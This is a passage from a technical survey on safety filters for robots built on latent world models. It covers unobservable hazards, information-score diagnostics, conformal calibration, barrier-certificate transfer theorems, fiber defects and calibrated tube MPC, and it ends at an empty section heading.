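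When a planner controlled the ball, the ball reached 72% of reachable goals with the separate encoder's filter, the same as without a filter, but 39% with the filter on the world model's latent state. It hit the block in 1% of runs instead of 11%, and a wall in 6% instead of 37%. These results come from one maze and one world model, and a separate encoder can recover only what the observations contain.

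## Robots whose cameras cannot see the danger

Some dangers never show in the observations, and Mootz and colleagues prove that no encoder can recover them. If a pan of wax looks the same at 60°C and at 80°C, any encoder that receives one color image at a time must map both temperatures to the same latent state.

In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy tested what a safety filter does when a robot's cameras cannot see the danger. (The paper also appeared as *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*) They distinguished two problems and built one robot experiment for each. In an estimation gap, the latent state does not determine whether the system is safe now. In a prediction gap, the latent state shows a failure once it has happened, but the model cannot forecast it.

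### Hot wax

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and could move it only up or down. The wax was not allowed to overheat. The arm carried a color camera and an infrared camera, and the researchers recorded 180 runs with a person at the controls. A program labeled the wax as overheated whenever its average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75, which they equate with about 77°C. They then trained one latent safety filter on color images alone and another on both color and infrared images.

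In the tests, the task policy held the pan over the hotplate, so safety depended entirely on the filter. The color-only filter's backup policy left the pan there in 17 of 20 trials, while the two-camera filter's backup policy lifted it in all 20. The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals for the lift rates do not overlap: 4% to 39% for the color-only filter and 80% to 100% for the two-camera filter.

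The failure occurred because the color images contained too little information to match the infrared-based labels. Both filters learned from the same labels, so bad labels were not the cause.

In simulation, this can produce a harmful backup policy. A vehicle heats up while it is on a hot plate, but its color camera shows the burn only after the vehicle leaves. In a world model trained on those images, driving off the plate leads to failure and staying on it does not. Reachability analysis selects the action with the highest safety value, so the vehicle stops on the plate and burns. Kim and colleagues describe this as avoiding seeing the failure rather than avoiding the failure itself. With infrared images added, the vehicle accelerates off the plate in time. Solving the reachability equation more accurately would not have helped the color-only vehicle, because staying put was the safest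 choice in its model.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the other experiment, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may contain rice. More than five grains on the table count as a spill. The camera can see spilled rice but not whether the bottle is full, though a touch sensor provides some evidence of that.

Here the safety component is a look-ahead shield. The task policy proposes 16 actions, about a second of movement, and the world model predicts eight frames of the result. A classifier gives each frame a spill probability, and the shield compares the highest one with a threshold. If it is below the threshold, the robot carries out half the actions and plans again. Otherwise the robot holds still.

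Kim and colleagues tilted a full bottle 50 times without the shield. For many action sequences that caused a spill, the color-only model predicted a lower probability of failure than a model that also used the touch sensor. Full and empty bottles look alike to the camera, so the color-only model can only predict an average over both, just as the transition model fitted to the cart's log without speeds did.

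### Hidden variables that have names

Engineers dealt with hidden variables long before world models existed. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which tracks an estimate of each variable and the estimate's uncertainty. It predicts how both change using the equations of motion, then updates them whenever a measurement arrives.

Suppose an engineer knows that the wax starts at 60°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C, and heats by 0.5°C a second, with an independent random error each second whose standard deviation is 0.5°C. After 20 seconds without a thermometer reading, the estimate is 70°C and its standard deviation is √(1 + 20 × 0.25), or about 2.4°C. If the robot lifts the pan when the estimate plus two standard deviations reaches 77°C, it would do so after about 24 seconds. The average pan takes 34 seconds to reach 77°C, so the robot gives up about ten seconds of heating because it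 has no thermometer.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) does something similar for a finite list of states. Its shield tracks every state consistent with the actions and observations so far. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. As long as "full" and "empty" are both possible, such a shield would keep the bottle upright.

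Because a person wrote "temperature" or "full" into the model, these methods can guard against a danger that no sensor shows. A latent world model has no such hand-written variables. It is trained mostly to predict future observations, and those predictions do not depend on a temperature that does not affect the images. The task may not require the variable either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action.

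### Measuring what an image reveals

To find an estimation gap before a robot goes into use, Kim and colleagues measure how much an image reveals about the safety label. Let H(Y) be the entropy of the label Y, a measure of how uncertain it is before anyone sees the image. Let H(Y | X) be the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the image X. The mutual information is the difference:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

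Dividing it by H(Y) gives a score between 0, when the image reveals nothing about safety, and 1, when it settles the question.

Nobody can calculate H(Y | X) exactly for camera images. The team therefore freezes the world model's image encoder and trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the encoder's output. The probe's cross-entropy, which rises as it gives the true label a lower probability, can't be lower than H(Y | X) apart from sampling error. Substituting this cross-entropy for H(Y | X) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

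| Task | Images | Information score | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax | Color | 0.221 | 87.0% |
| | Infrared | 0.801 | 96.9% |
| | Both | 0.853 | 97.9% |
| Simulated vehicle | Color | 0.182 | 86.4% |
| | Infrared | 0.909 | 98.2% |
| | Both | 0.903 | 98.1% |

The color camera looks almost good enough when judged by accuracy, but not when judged by information score. Accuracy is misleading when most images are safe. Suppose 20 of 100 photographs show overheated wax. A probe that always answers "safe" is right 80% of the time without using the photographs. If 10 of the 20 overheated pans have visibly melted wax and the other 10 look like safe ones, the best probe is right 90% of the time, but its information score is only 0.37.

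The score has limits, and the results for wax come from only four test runs. Because the probe reads the encoder's output, a low score does not show whether the camera missed the information or the encoder dropped it, as happened with the block in the maze. An engineer who gets a low score should therefore try a separate encoder before buying another sensor. The score also covers only one image at a time, so it leaves out whatever a world model's memory can add.

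Mootz and colleagues add in *Latent Safety Filters* that an information score ignores how the missing variable changes over time, and that how it changes affects whether any guarantee is possible.

To find a prediction gap, Kim and colleagues give the world model a few recorded frames, have it predict the next 16 steps under the recorded actions, and compare the predicted safety label with the true one. An average over all these runs hides the cases that matter, because most runs are presumably easy. In the rice task, the color-only model had an F1 score of 0.988 and the model with touch had 0.991. The two models gave different labels on less than 1% of the runs, and within that small group the color-only model missed a real spill in 39% of cases, raised a false alarm in 36% and was right in 25%.

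In the simulated vehicle's rollout test, the color-only and two-camera models each missed failures in 1.2% of all rollouts and differed only in their false alarms. Yet only the vehicle using the color-only model parked on the hot plate. This may be because the recorded runs used random actions, whereas training a backup policy favors whichever actions the model wrongly rates as safe.

### Extra sensors during training

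An infrared camera on every robot would close the gap in the wax task, but Kim and colleagues found that the robot may need one only during training. They gave a world model color images as input and trained it to predict both the color and the infrared images. The finished filter runs on the color camera alone. These are the results of 20 trials with each filter:

| Cameras in training | Camera at run time | Pan lifted | Infrared brightness when the filter intervened |
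|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Color | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Color and infrared | Color | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Color and infrared | Color and infrared | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |

The lift rate measures what the backup policy does after it takes over, and the last column shows when it takes over. The extra training did not make up for the missing camera in the timing. With infrared at run time, the filter usually intervened only when the wax was close to the limit of 0.75. Without infrared, it intervened earlier on average and at widely varying temperatures. In a kitchen, such a filter would take some pans off the heat long before the food was done.

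The information score of the new model's encoder was 0.15, about as low as the color-only encoder's. This is expected, because training cannot add information to a color image, but it means the score did not predict which filter would lift the pan. The model did improve at forecasting the results of its actions, with an F1 score of 0.943 in the rollout test, compared with 0.986 for the model with both cameras. A robot can learn that lifting a pan cools the wax without being able to see how hot the wax is. Kim and colleagues could not determine whether the gain came from a better latent state or from better predicted dynamics.

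Machine-learning researchers call such training-only data privileged information. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it more extensively, in simulators that can report the true state. During training, the networks that estimate reward and cost receive that state, while the policy receives only its normal observations. In simulated benchmarks, the agent was safer and earned more reward than earlier safe reinforcement learning methods.

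The paper also uses a theorem to argue that agents without privileged information underestimate future risk. The theorem seems too weak to support that conclusion. It compares the highest value attainable by an agent that sees the state with the highest attainable by one that does not, and these values come from different policies. If the policy is fixed and the belief about the hidden state is correct, calculating with or without access to the state gives the same expected cost. The color-only model's underestimate of spill risk is better evidence that this can happen in practice, although it comes from one task.

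### Calibrating the spill threshold

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues left the world model unchanged and used conformal calibration to choose the shield's threshold. They wanted the shield to accept at most 12% of the action sequences that cause a spill. They ranked the 50 recorded spills by predicted spill probability and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest value. A new spill is equally likely to take any of 51 ranks among them, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 6/51, or 11.8%.

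The threshold came out at 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the color-only model. In other words, the color-only model had given six real spills a probability of about 2% or less, so the shield has to stop the robot at almost any hint of danger. Each shield then faced 50 full bottles and 50 empty ones:

| Shield | Tilted a full bottle and spilled | Tilted an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Color only | 14% | 18% |
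| Color and touch | 14% | 60% |

With either shield, the robot spilled at close to the intended rate. But the color-only shield treated full and empty bottles almost alike, and it met its limit by blocking the pour most of the time.

The 12% applies only to spills, so it does not depend on how many bottles are full. It requires new spills to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which may not be true if the bottle is heavier or tilted differently.

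### Hazards that nobody has labeled

All of these diagnostics and remedies require labels. Kim and colleagues could calculate the score of 0.221 for color images only because the infrared camera had recorded which pans were too hot. The calibration also required someone to identify 50 spills. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks in which they could control what the robot observes, and that missing information is harder to identify in more complex settings.

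UNISafe tries to get around this by treating anything unfamiliar as dangerous. Seo and colleagues tested it on a simulated car, using training data from 1,000 safe runs and no failures. The filter still classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones correctly, because the forbidden region was exactly the part of the track missing from the data. In the harder block-pulling task, a version trained only on successful runs failed 28% of the time, compared with 20% for the version also trained on labeled failures.

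Hidden heat is different because it can be dangerous and familiar at once. Suppose a kitchen robot learns from thousands of color recordings in which wax often overheats unnoticed. These scenes are all familiar, so networks trained on them would probably agree. UNISafe also excludes uncertainty that comes from hidden variables and random noise, because reacting to it makes the filter too cautious. In the block-pulling task, a version that did not separate out this uncertainty left 28% of runs unfinished, compared with 8% for UNISafe, and its failure rate was only slightly lower (18% versus 20%). Cao and Bansal's method compares each prediction with the next observation, so it would not react either as long as the overheating wax looked the way the model predicted.

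Neither a Kalman filter nor a world model would detect a forgotten hazard. If the engineer leaves temperature out of a Kalman filter, it tracks everything else and the wax burns. But a colleague can read the engineer's list of variables and notice that temperature is missing. The latent state in the wax experiment is 544 unnamed numbers. To find out whether any of them track temperature, someone has to think of temperature first and then measure it.

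## When a barrier certificate on the latent state covers the physical system

A proof about the 544 numbers in the wax robot's latent state could still guarantee that the wax doesn't overheat if two conditions hold. The numbers must change roughly as the latent model predicts, and no pan of overheated wax can correspond to a latent state classified as safe in the proof. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 turn these conditions into margins on a barrier function.

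### The barrier inequality

In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that a system stays in a safe set exactly when its barrier function h never decreases at the edge of the set, where h = 0. According to Ames and colleagues, several later methods were stricter than necessary and did not let h decrease anywhere. Such a rule would stop a cart from ever moving closer to a wall. The modern condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

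rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. If α is 2 per second, h can fall at a rate of up to 2 when it equals 1, and up to 0.2 when it equals 0.1. At zero it cannot fall at all. For a system that moves in steps, the condition is that the next value of h is at least (1 − α) times the present one, with α between 0 and 1.

The inequality has to hold in every state of the safe set, and Wang and colleagues note in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that no universal formula exists for finding a function that satisfies it. The search is much easier in a latent space with two or three variables, but the physical machine does not follow the latent equations exactly.

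### The transfer theorem

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out how the difference affects the guarantees. In its setup, an encoder E turns the physical state x into a latent state z, and the controller chooses its action from z alone. The forward-conjugacy error γ (not a discount factor here) measures how far the latent model departs from the physical system. In discrete time, the next latent state can be found by letting the physical system take a step and encoding the result, or by encoding the current state and letting the latent model take the step. γ is the largest distance between the two results over all physical states in the region of interest. In continuous time, it is the largest difference between the actual and predicted rates of change of z.

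Suppose h meets the barrier inequality in the latent model, and let L be its steepest slope. On the physical machine, the rate of change of h can differ from the model's prediction by at most L × γ, so

rate of change of h(E(x)) ≥ −α × h(E(x)) − Lγ.

When h(E(x)) equals −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall further. The physical states with h(E(x)) ≥ −Lγ/α therefore form a forward invariant set. Model error weakens the guarantee by a fixed margin of Lγ/α, however long the machine runs. It does not add up with each predicted step, as it does in a look-ahead shield, because the controller reapplies the inequality at every moment using a newly encoded state.

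The machine is safe only if the invariant set contains no unsafe states. The theorem therefore also requires that no unsafe physical state maps to a latent state with h ≥ −Lγ/α. This means the invariant set must also exclude any safe state that maps to the same latent state as an unsafe one.

Lutkus and colleagues also prove a version that compares the two motions in the physical space instead of the latent one. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) transfers barriers from one system to another in a related way, using a function that bounds how far apart the two systems' outputs can get.

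One of the examples from Lutkus and colleagues meets every condition. A controller steers one of two simulated cars, which must stay at least 4.5 units apart. A hand-written encoder reduces six variables to three: the relative position of the cars (two numbers) and the heading of the steered car. The barrier is the distance between the cars minus 5, so its slope L is 1. An unmodeled disturbance can change the car's velocity by up to 1, so γ = 1. With α = 2, the margin is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, and the distance never falls below 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the cars together, the steered car reached its goal and kept the required distance. The proof works because the encoder preserves the distance between the cars, which is the quantity the specification limits.

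### When the encoder is learned

Lutkus and colleagues tested a parallel theorem about stability on a learned encoder. They trained the encoder to compress the four variables of a simulated cart-pole into two, along with a latent model, and designed a balancing controller in the latent space. The theorem replaces the barrier with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the balanced latent state and positive elsewhere. In the latent model, each step multiplies V by at most ρ. On the simulated cart-pole, each step can also add up to Lγ, so V settles at or below Lγ/(1 − ρ).

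They estimated L at 25.60, γ at 0.0183 and ρ at 0.85, which puts the settling level at about 3.13. The largest level set of V inside the region they examined has the value 6.71. If a cart-pole starts with V at 6.71 or less, V should therefore approach 3.13 or lower. If the model error had been a little more than twice as large, the settling level would have reached 6.71 and the theorem would have guaranteed nothing.

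This is an illustration rather than a proof, because Lutkus and colleagues checked the premises only on a grid of points and in simulated runs. They state that they do not rigorously verify the system's stability. The result also concerns only the latent state, and because many cart-pole states map to the balanced latent state, the theorem does not rule out drifting among them. In the simulations, the system still settled at the true balance point.

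The model error can be much harder to control on a more complex machine. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the theorem to a simulated quadrotor that carries a load on a rod through a gate. Their encoder reduces 16 variables to eight, and three latent barriers cover vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the swing of the load. To allow for measurement error, they encode the set of states the quadrotor could be in and use the lowest barrier value in that set. The quadrotor passed through the gate without collision in all five trials, compared with one of five when the controller used only the estimated state.

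However, the largest model error in 547 test steps near the gate was 2.46. For the vertical barrier, the theorem would require a safety margin of about 2.69, but the controller's margin was 0.36. The margins for the other two barriers were also too small. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a certified transfer, and attribute most of the error to extreme swings near the edge of the training data. The five successful flights are encouraging, but too few to substitute for a proof.

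### A failure that leaves no model error

A small γ sometimes means that the encoder has kept everything important. Suppose an encoder keeps only the cart's cell and drops its speed. A cart that holds its speed moves forward by zero to three cells, so the model can do no better than predict 1.5, and γ is at least 1.5. The missing speed appears in the model error because it affects how the latent state moves.

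In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues construct a system where the missing variable does not appear. It has two variables:

rate of change of x₁ = u

rate of change of x₂ = b × x₁ − a × x₂

The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, and u is the control. The system is safe as long as the true safety value, 1 − x₁ − ℓ × x₂, is at least zero. When a is negative, x₂ grows by itself.

Suppose a = −1 and ℓ = 0.5, x₁ starts at 0, and the controller does nothing. If x₂ starts at exactly zero, it stays there and the safety value stays at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it grows exponentially, and the safety value reaches zero after 5.3 seconds and is about −109 after ten. The latent state is zero throughout both runs.

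The latent model needs only the first equation, which is exact, so γ is zero. The latent barrier 1 − z satisfies the barrier inequality for every α and equals 1 throughout both runs. Mootz and colleagues define a certificate as a function of the latent state that never exceeds the true safety value in any reachable state. At z = 0, such a function has a single value, but the true safety value eventually drops below any number, so no latent barrier can be a certificate.

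For the same reason, no monitor that uses only latent states and actions can detect the failure. Its inputs are identical in the safe and unsafe runs, even if it has access to the whole history, so its output must be the same in both. Comparing each prediction with the next latent state, as Cao and Bansal's filter does, gives an error of zero in both runs. The robot that left its wax on the hotplate is a physical example of a similar problem.

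This does not contradict the transfer theorem. Every latent state in this system has an unsafe physical state in its fiber, so no latent set can meet the requirement that excludes unsafe states. But engineers who measured only γ would not find out that the requirement fails.

The impossibility result depends on three properties of the hidden variable. Removing any of them changes the outcome:

- **It leaves no trace in the latent state.** If x₂ also changed x₁ at a rate of c × x₂, a program could calculate it from the latent motion by subtracting u from the rate of change of x₁ and dividing by c. With c = 0.01, though, this multiplies any measurement noise by 100.
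- **It grows by itself.** If a is positive and x₁ stays bounded, x₂ stays within a limited range.
- **It can reduce safety without limit.** If the safety value is 1 − x₁ − ℓ × tanh(x₂), the hidden variable can lower it by at most ℓ. The function 1 − z − ℓ is then a valid certificate, even though x₂ still grows forever.

In a real machine, the harm usually has some limit; for example, wax cannot get hotter than the hotplate under it. A certificate then exists, but it may be useless. If the plate can reach 200°C and the wax must stay below 77°C, a certificate has to allow for the wax being 123 degrees too hot in any latent state compatible with a long time on the plate, so it would classify all of those states as unsafe.

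### The fiber defect

For less extreme cases, Mootz and colleagues measure how much safety can vary within a fiber. They pick a reference state in each fiber and define the fiber defect D(z) as the largest amount by which the true safety of any reachable state in the fiber of z falls below that of the reference state. If safety is the same throughout the fiber, the defect is zero, and it does not matter what else the encoder dropped.

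Their theorem combines the defect with the margin for model error. Write φ for the latent barrier, to keep it apart from true safety, and D_max for the largest defect in any reachable fiber. If the system starts with φ at or above −Lγ/α, then at all later times

true safety ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D_max).

For a barrier certificate on the latent state to cover the physical system, the barrier inequality must hold in the latent model, D_max must be finite, and φ(z) must never exceed the true safety of the reference state. Training does not guarantee the last condition, so the designer has to ensure it.

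The two-variable system shows how the defect works. Let b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, keep x₁ at 0.5, and let x₂ start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The barrier 1 − z then reads 0.5 all the time, and the latent model is still exact. The reference state has x₂ = 0. What differs between the rows is how strongly x₂ shrinks by itself:

| a | Largest x₂ | Fiber defect | Barrier reading | Lowest true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
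| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | No limit | Infinite | 0.5 | No limit |

With a = 0.8, the system is safe, but its true margin is only a fifth of what the barrier indicates. With a = 0.25, the system becomes unsafe while the barrier reading stays at 0.5.

The second part of the bound is never positive, so by itself the theorem only limits how unsafe the system can become. To guarantee safety, the designer has to subtract both margins from the barrier and check that the lowered barrier still satisfies the inequality. The controller then keeps φ at or above D_max, where true safety is at least zero.

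Calculating the defect exactly requires searching every reachable state in every fiber. Mootz and colleagues prove a simpler bound for hidden variables that contract, meaning that two copies of the system with the same latent state but different hidden values move closer together at a rate of at least a. If the hidden variables start within V₀ of zero, and the rest of the system pushes on them at a rate of at most κ, they stay within V₀ + κ/a of zero. The defect is at most twice that distance times the steepest slope of the safety value along the fiber. For the first row of the table, this gives 2 × (0.8 + 0.5/0.8) × 0.5, or about 1.4, while the true defect is 0.4. The system in that row is safe, but the simpler bound is too loose to prove it.

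### Which hidden directions matter

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues give an almost exact condition for when a certificate exists. An engineer who knows the equations of motion and the encoder finds all the directions of the state space that never affect the latent state. The state shrinks by itself along some of these directions and grows along others. If the safety value does not depend on any of the growing directions, it is safety-detectable.

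If the safety value is safety-detectable, then the fiber defect is finite and any latent barrier that meets the theorem's other conditions transfers with a finite margin. If the safety value is not safety-detectable, no continuous certificate exists. Both results assume that the variables the latent state reveals stay bounded and that no hidden direction is exactly on the border between growing and shrinking. The negative result also requires that the starting states vary and that the safety value does not rise forever in at least one run.

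A safety certificate needs less information than a stabilizing controller, which needs information about every growing direction. In the two-variable system, if the safety function were just 1 − x₁, x₂ could grow forever without making the system unsafe. The test also doesn't depend on the policy, because two states with the same latent history always receive the same actions. Engineers can therefore run it before they train a controller or a barrier, but they need the true equations, which most users of a world model lack.

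This failure can occur even with an encoder that looks reasonable. Suppose an encoder for a cart-pole keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but drops the cart's position and speed. On a frictionless track, the pole's motion depends only on its angle, its angular speed and the force on the cart, so the latent model can be exact. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs on a track that extends 2 meters to either side of the center. Both start with the pole at rest and tilted by 0.1 radians. One cart starts at rest in the center, and the other starts 1.5 meters from the center, moving at 0.5 meters per second. The latent histories and the controller's actions are identical in both runs, but the first cart runs off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second runs off the other end after 1.8 seconds.

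The cart's position neither grows nor shrinks exponentially, so the linear theorem excludes this borderline case. The impossibility argument still applies directly, because a cart that starts out rolling with its pole upright keeps rolling forever.

### Learned encoders with and without a safety readout

Mootz and colleagues then trained small encoders that compress the cart-pole's four variables into two numbers. The plain version learned to predict how the latent state changes and to imitate an expert controller. The other version also had to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state, a requirement they call a safety readout. They trained 30 encoders of each kind and let each one control the cart-pole. One plain encoder drove the cart off the track, so they left it out of the comparison.

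For the rest, they used simulated runs to estimate the model error and how much safety varies within fibers. They then checked whether any of the barrier's range was left after subtracting both margins. If so, the estimated bound is non-vacuous, meaning it would guarantee safety in some states if the estimates were correct.

| | Plain | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the recovered cart position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
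| Average model error γ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Average margin for model error (α = 4) | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a non-vacuous estimated bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The barrier's value is at most 1. For a typical plain encoder, the two margins add up to about 1, so subtracting them leaves nothing. With the safety readout, they add up to about 0.4.

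The encoders with the readout had slightly higher model error on average, though the difference could be due to chance. Engineers who chose an encoder by its prediction accuracy would therefore have had no reason to prefer the ones with usable bounds.

The number of usable encoders depends partly on α, because a larger α reduces the margin needed for model error. With the readout, 3 of 30 encoders were usable at α = 1 and all 30 were usable at α = 8. None of the plain encoders were usable at any value tested.

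These estimates do not certify any of the encoders. They come from sampled states, so they can miss the worst state in a fiber, and Mootz and colleagues say they can be too high or too low. They also do not show that the plain encoders behave dangerously, since 59 of the 60 kept the cart on the track. The one failure is a useful warning, though, because the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier still read 0.26.

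The experiment is also easier than the cases that motivate it. The encoders received the physical state directly instead of images, and training used the true cart position. Someone had to know that position mattered, as with temperature in the wax experiment. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues point out that both margins require the true state, while engineers usually have only logs that label each outcome safe or unsafe. With yes-or-no labels, the defect is 1 whenever any fiber contains both labels, so it cannot rank encoders. They therefore compared encoders by how often safe and unsafe transitions fall into the same cell.

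### Why prediction training can drop an unstable variable

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that a popular training method allows the kind of information loss seen in a pole-only encoder.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains an encoder and a latent model to predict the next latent state, without reconstructing the image. A second training term stops the encoder from giving every image the same latent state. Toso and colleagues study SIGReg, a version of this term that favors latent states distributed like a standard Gaussian.

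Suppose a system has one variable that grows by 20% per step and another that halves, and that actions affect both. An encoder that keeps only the shrinking variable can predict its next value perfectly from the current value and the action. If the shrinking variable has a Gaussian distribution in the data, rescaling it also satisfies SIGReg. Both training terms are then at their minimum, even though the encoder has dropped the growing variable. If that variable starts at 0.01 and nothing corrects it, it reaches 91 after 50 steps. Toso and colleagues prove that a controller can stabilize a linear system from its latent state only if every direction that does not shrink by itself eventually affects the latent state. Here the growing variable never does, so no controller that uses this encoder can stabilize the system.

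The proof shows that such an encoder is an optimal solution to the training problem, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The experiments give mixed evidence that it will. In a simulated cart-pole task, Toso and colleagues gave the encoder images and the measured physical state. They built a standard linear controller from the latent model's behavior near the balance point. With SIGReg, this controller failed all ten trials, but planners that search through predicted futures succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials with the same encoders. So the encoders kept enough information to balance the pole, but the latent model was not accurate enough near the balance point for the linear controller.

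Their remedy is an additional training task in which another network reconstructs all the actions in a short sequence from only its first and last latent states. They prove that, for linear systems with sufficiently varied actions, an encoder that allows perfect reconstruction keeps every direction the actions can influence within the sequence. Reconstruction is imperfect in practice, but with this task added, the linear controller balanced the pole in all ten trials. In a simulated walking task, a planner moved the robot forward 9.15 meters on average, compared with less than 0.7 meters with SIGReg.

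The remedy did not help with every encoder. When Toso and colleagues froze an image network called DINOv2 and trained only the layers after it, no version produced a working linear controller. They conclude that the extra task cannot recover information that the frozen network has discarded. This may not be the full explanation, because they say the trainable layers also received the measured state.

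The remedy's main limit for safety is that it helps the latent state keep information only about things the actions can influence. The world model in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues was trained with this extra task, but its latent state still left out the block. The robot's pushes move the ball but never the block, so an encoder can reconstruct every push without recording where the block is.

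## Planning from pixels with calibrated error bounds

A latent barrier certificate depends on the largest model error over a whole region, which engineers working from images can only estimate from samples. Conformal calibration gives them a weaker, probabilistic bound on the error. To use it, they need a planner that tolerates errors up to a stated size.

### Keeping a tube clear of obstacles

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, observes the result and plans again. Ordinary MPC treats the model as exact, so its plan may pass so close to an obstacle that a small error causes a collision. Robust MPC assumes every prediction may be wrong by up to a known amount. It surrounds the planned path with a tube containing every state those errors could produce, and accepts the plan only if the whole tube is clear of obstacles.

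A feedback controller keeps the tube from widening forever. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) gives the calculation for a two-wheeled balancing robot whose motor voltage can be off by up to 0.075 volts. At each step, feedback shrinks the deviation to 81.5% of its size, and the disturbance adds at most one unit. The tube's radius is therefore 1 unit after one step, 1.8 after two and 2.5 after three, and it never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.815), or about 5.4. If deviations didn't shrink, the radius would reach 20 units after 20 steps.

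The guarantee holds without exception if the disturbance bound is correct. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) also proves recursive feasibility, meaning that if the planner can find an acceptable plan now, it can find one at every later step. Without this property, a robot could follow a safe plan into a place from which no safe plan exists.

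The two most common kinds of tube MPC choose the feedback controller before planning starts, according to *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021). System level synthesis (SLS) chooses the feedback and the path together. It describes a controller by how a disturbance at one step affects each later state and action, so the planner can, for example, narrow the tube near an obstacle.

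### How SLS² calibrates its tube

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) combined SLS with a learned world model in *Pixels to Proofs* and called the result SLS². The planner receives only color images. An encoder reduces each image to five numbers for a two-jointed arm and twelve for a rope held by two arms. One image doesn't show speed, so the latent state also includes the change in these numbers since the previous image. When the team replaced this design with a predictor that received the last two encoded images, the arm's success rate at reaching a goal fell from 83.5% to 1%.

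To calibrate the model, they compare its predictions with the latent states that the encoder produces from the next images. They first estimate the usual size of the errors in each direction, as a matrix Σ. They then score each error e by eᵀΣ⁻¹e, which measures it relative to the usual size in its direction. The conformal recipe turns the scores into a threshold q. The errors that score at most q form an ellipsoid, which SLS uses as its disturbance bound.

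An excessive error at any step of a plan could push the system out of the tube, so SLS² divides the allowed failure probability δ equally among the plan's T steps. If an engineer allows 5% over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%. With n calibration errors, the threshold is the score of rank (n + 1) × 0.9975, rounded up. This rank exists only if (n + 1) × 0.0025 is at least 1, so the engineer needs at least 399 errors. With exactly 399, the threshold is the largest score in the set, and a single odd transition can make the tube very wide. With 3,999, the threshold is the tenth largest score.

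SLS² places two further limits on the tube. The tube must stay inside a region that contains about 90% of the calibration latent states, which keeps the planner close to states like those in the calibration data. It must also satisfy a learned constraint checker, a small network that scores latent states as safe or unsafe.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the latent state and the actions stay in their tubes throughout the plan. This holds because each step's error exceeds the calibrated bound with probability at most δ/T, so the probability that at least one of the T errors exceeds it is at most δ, even if the errors depend on each other. If none does, the SLS controller can handle every disturbance.

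This argument holds only if the errors made while the planner is in control are exchangeable with the calibration errors. The calibration transitions come from expert policies and scripted movements, but the planner chooses its own actions. The limit on familiar territory covers latent states, not actions, so an unusual action in a familiar state could still produce an unusually large error. The calibration data may also overlap with the training data. The main text describes them as held out, but according to the appendix they come from the same expert runs used to train the models. If the model has already trained on those transitions, its errors on them are probably smaller than they would be on new data.

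The theorem also assumes that deviations from the plan follow a linear approximation of the latent model. The model is a neural network, so the approximation gets worse as the tube widens. *Robust Nonlinear Optimal Control via System Level Synthesis* (2023) accounts for this by adding a term that grows with the square of the deviation, multiplied by a bound on the model's curvature. SLS² has no such term, but this looks fixable because the latent model is a known network whose curvature engineers could try to bound.

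Even if every premise holds, the guarantee covers one plan of five or ten steps, while runs last up to about 100 steps. Nath and colleagues set the failure level at 10% for their cube task. That allows 1% per step in a ten-step plan, which adds up to 100% over 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing about a run of that length. To limit the risk to 10% over 100 steps, they would need 0.1% per step and at least 999 calibration errors. They had 49,400, which is enough, but the tube would be wider. For the rope task they set the failure level at 40%, so the theorem guarantees only at least a 60% probability that the state stays in the tube during a plan.

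The theorem also covers only the latent state. Whether a state in the tube is physically safe depends on the constraint checker, which the team calibrated separately on images of violations. Suppose the checker accepts at most 5% of such images. That figure applies to images like those in the calibration set, but the planner visits only states that the checker accepts, so if the tube holds, every violation the robot encounters is one that the checker missed. The 5% does not limit how often the planner finds such states, and a planner that searches for efficient routes may select them more often if they offer a shortcut.

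### Safety rates in simulation

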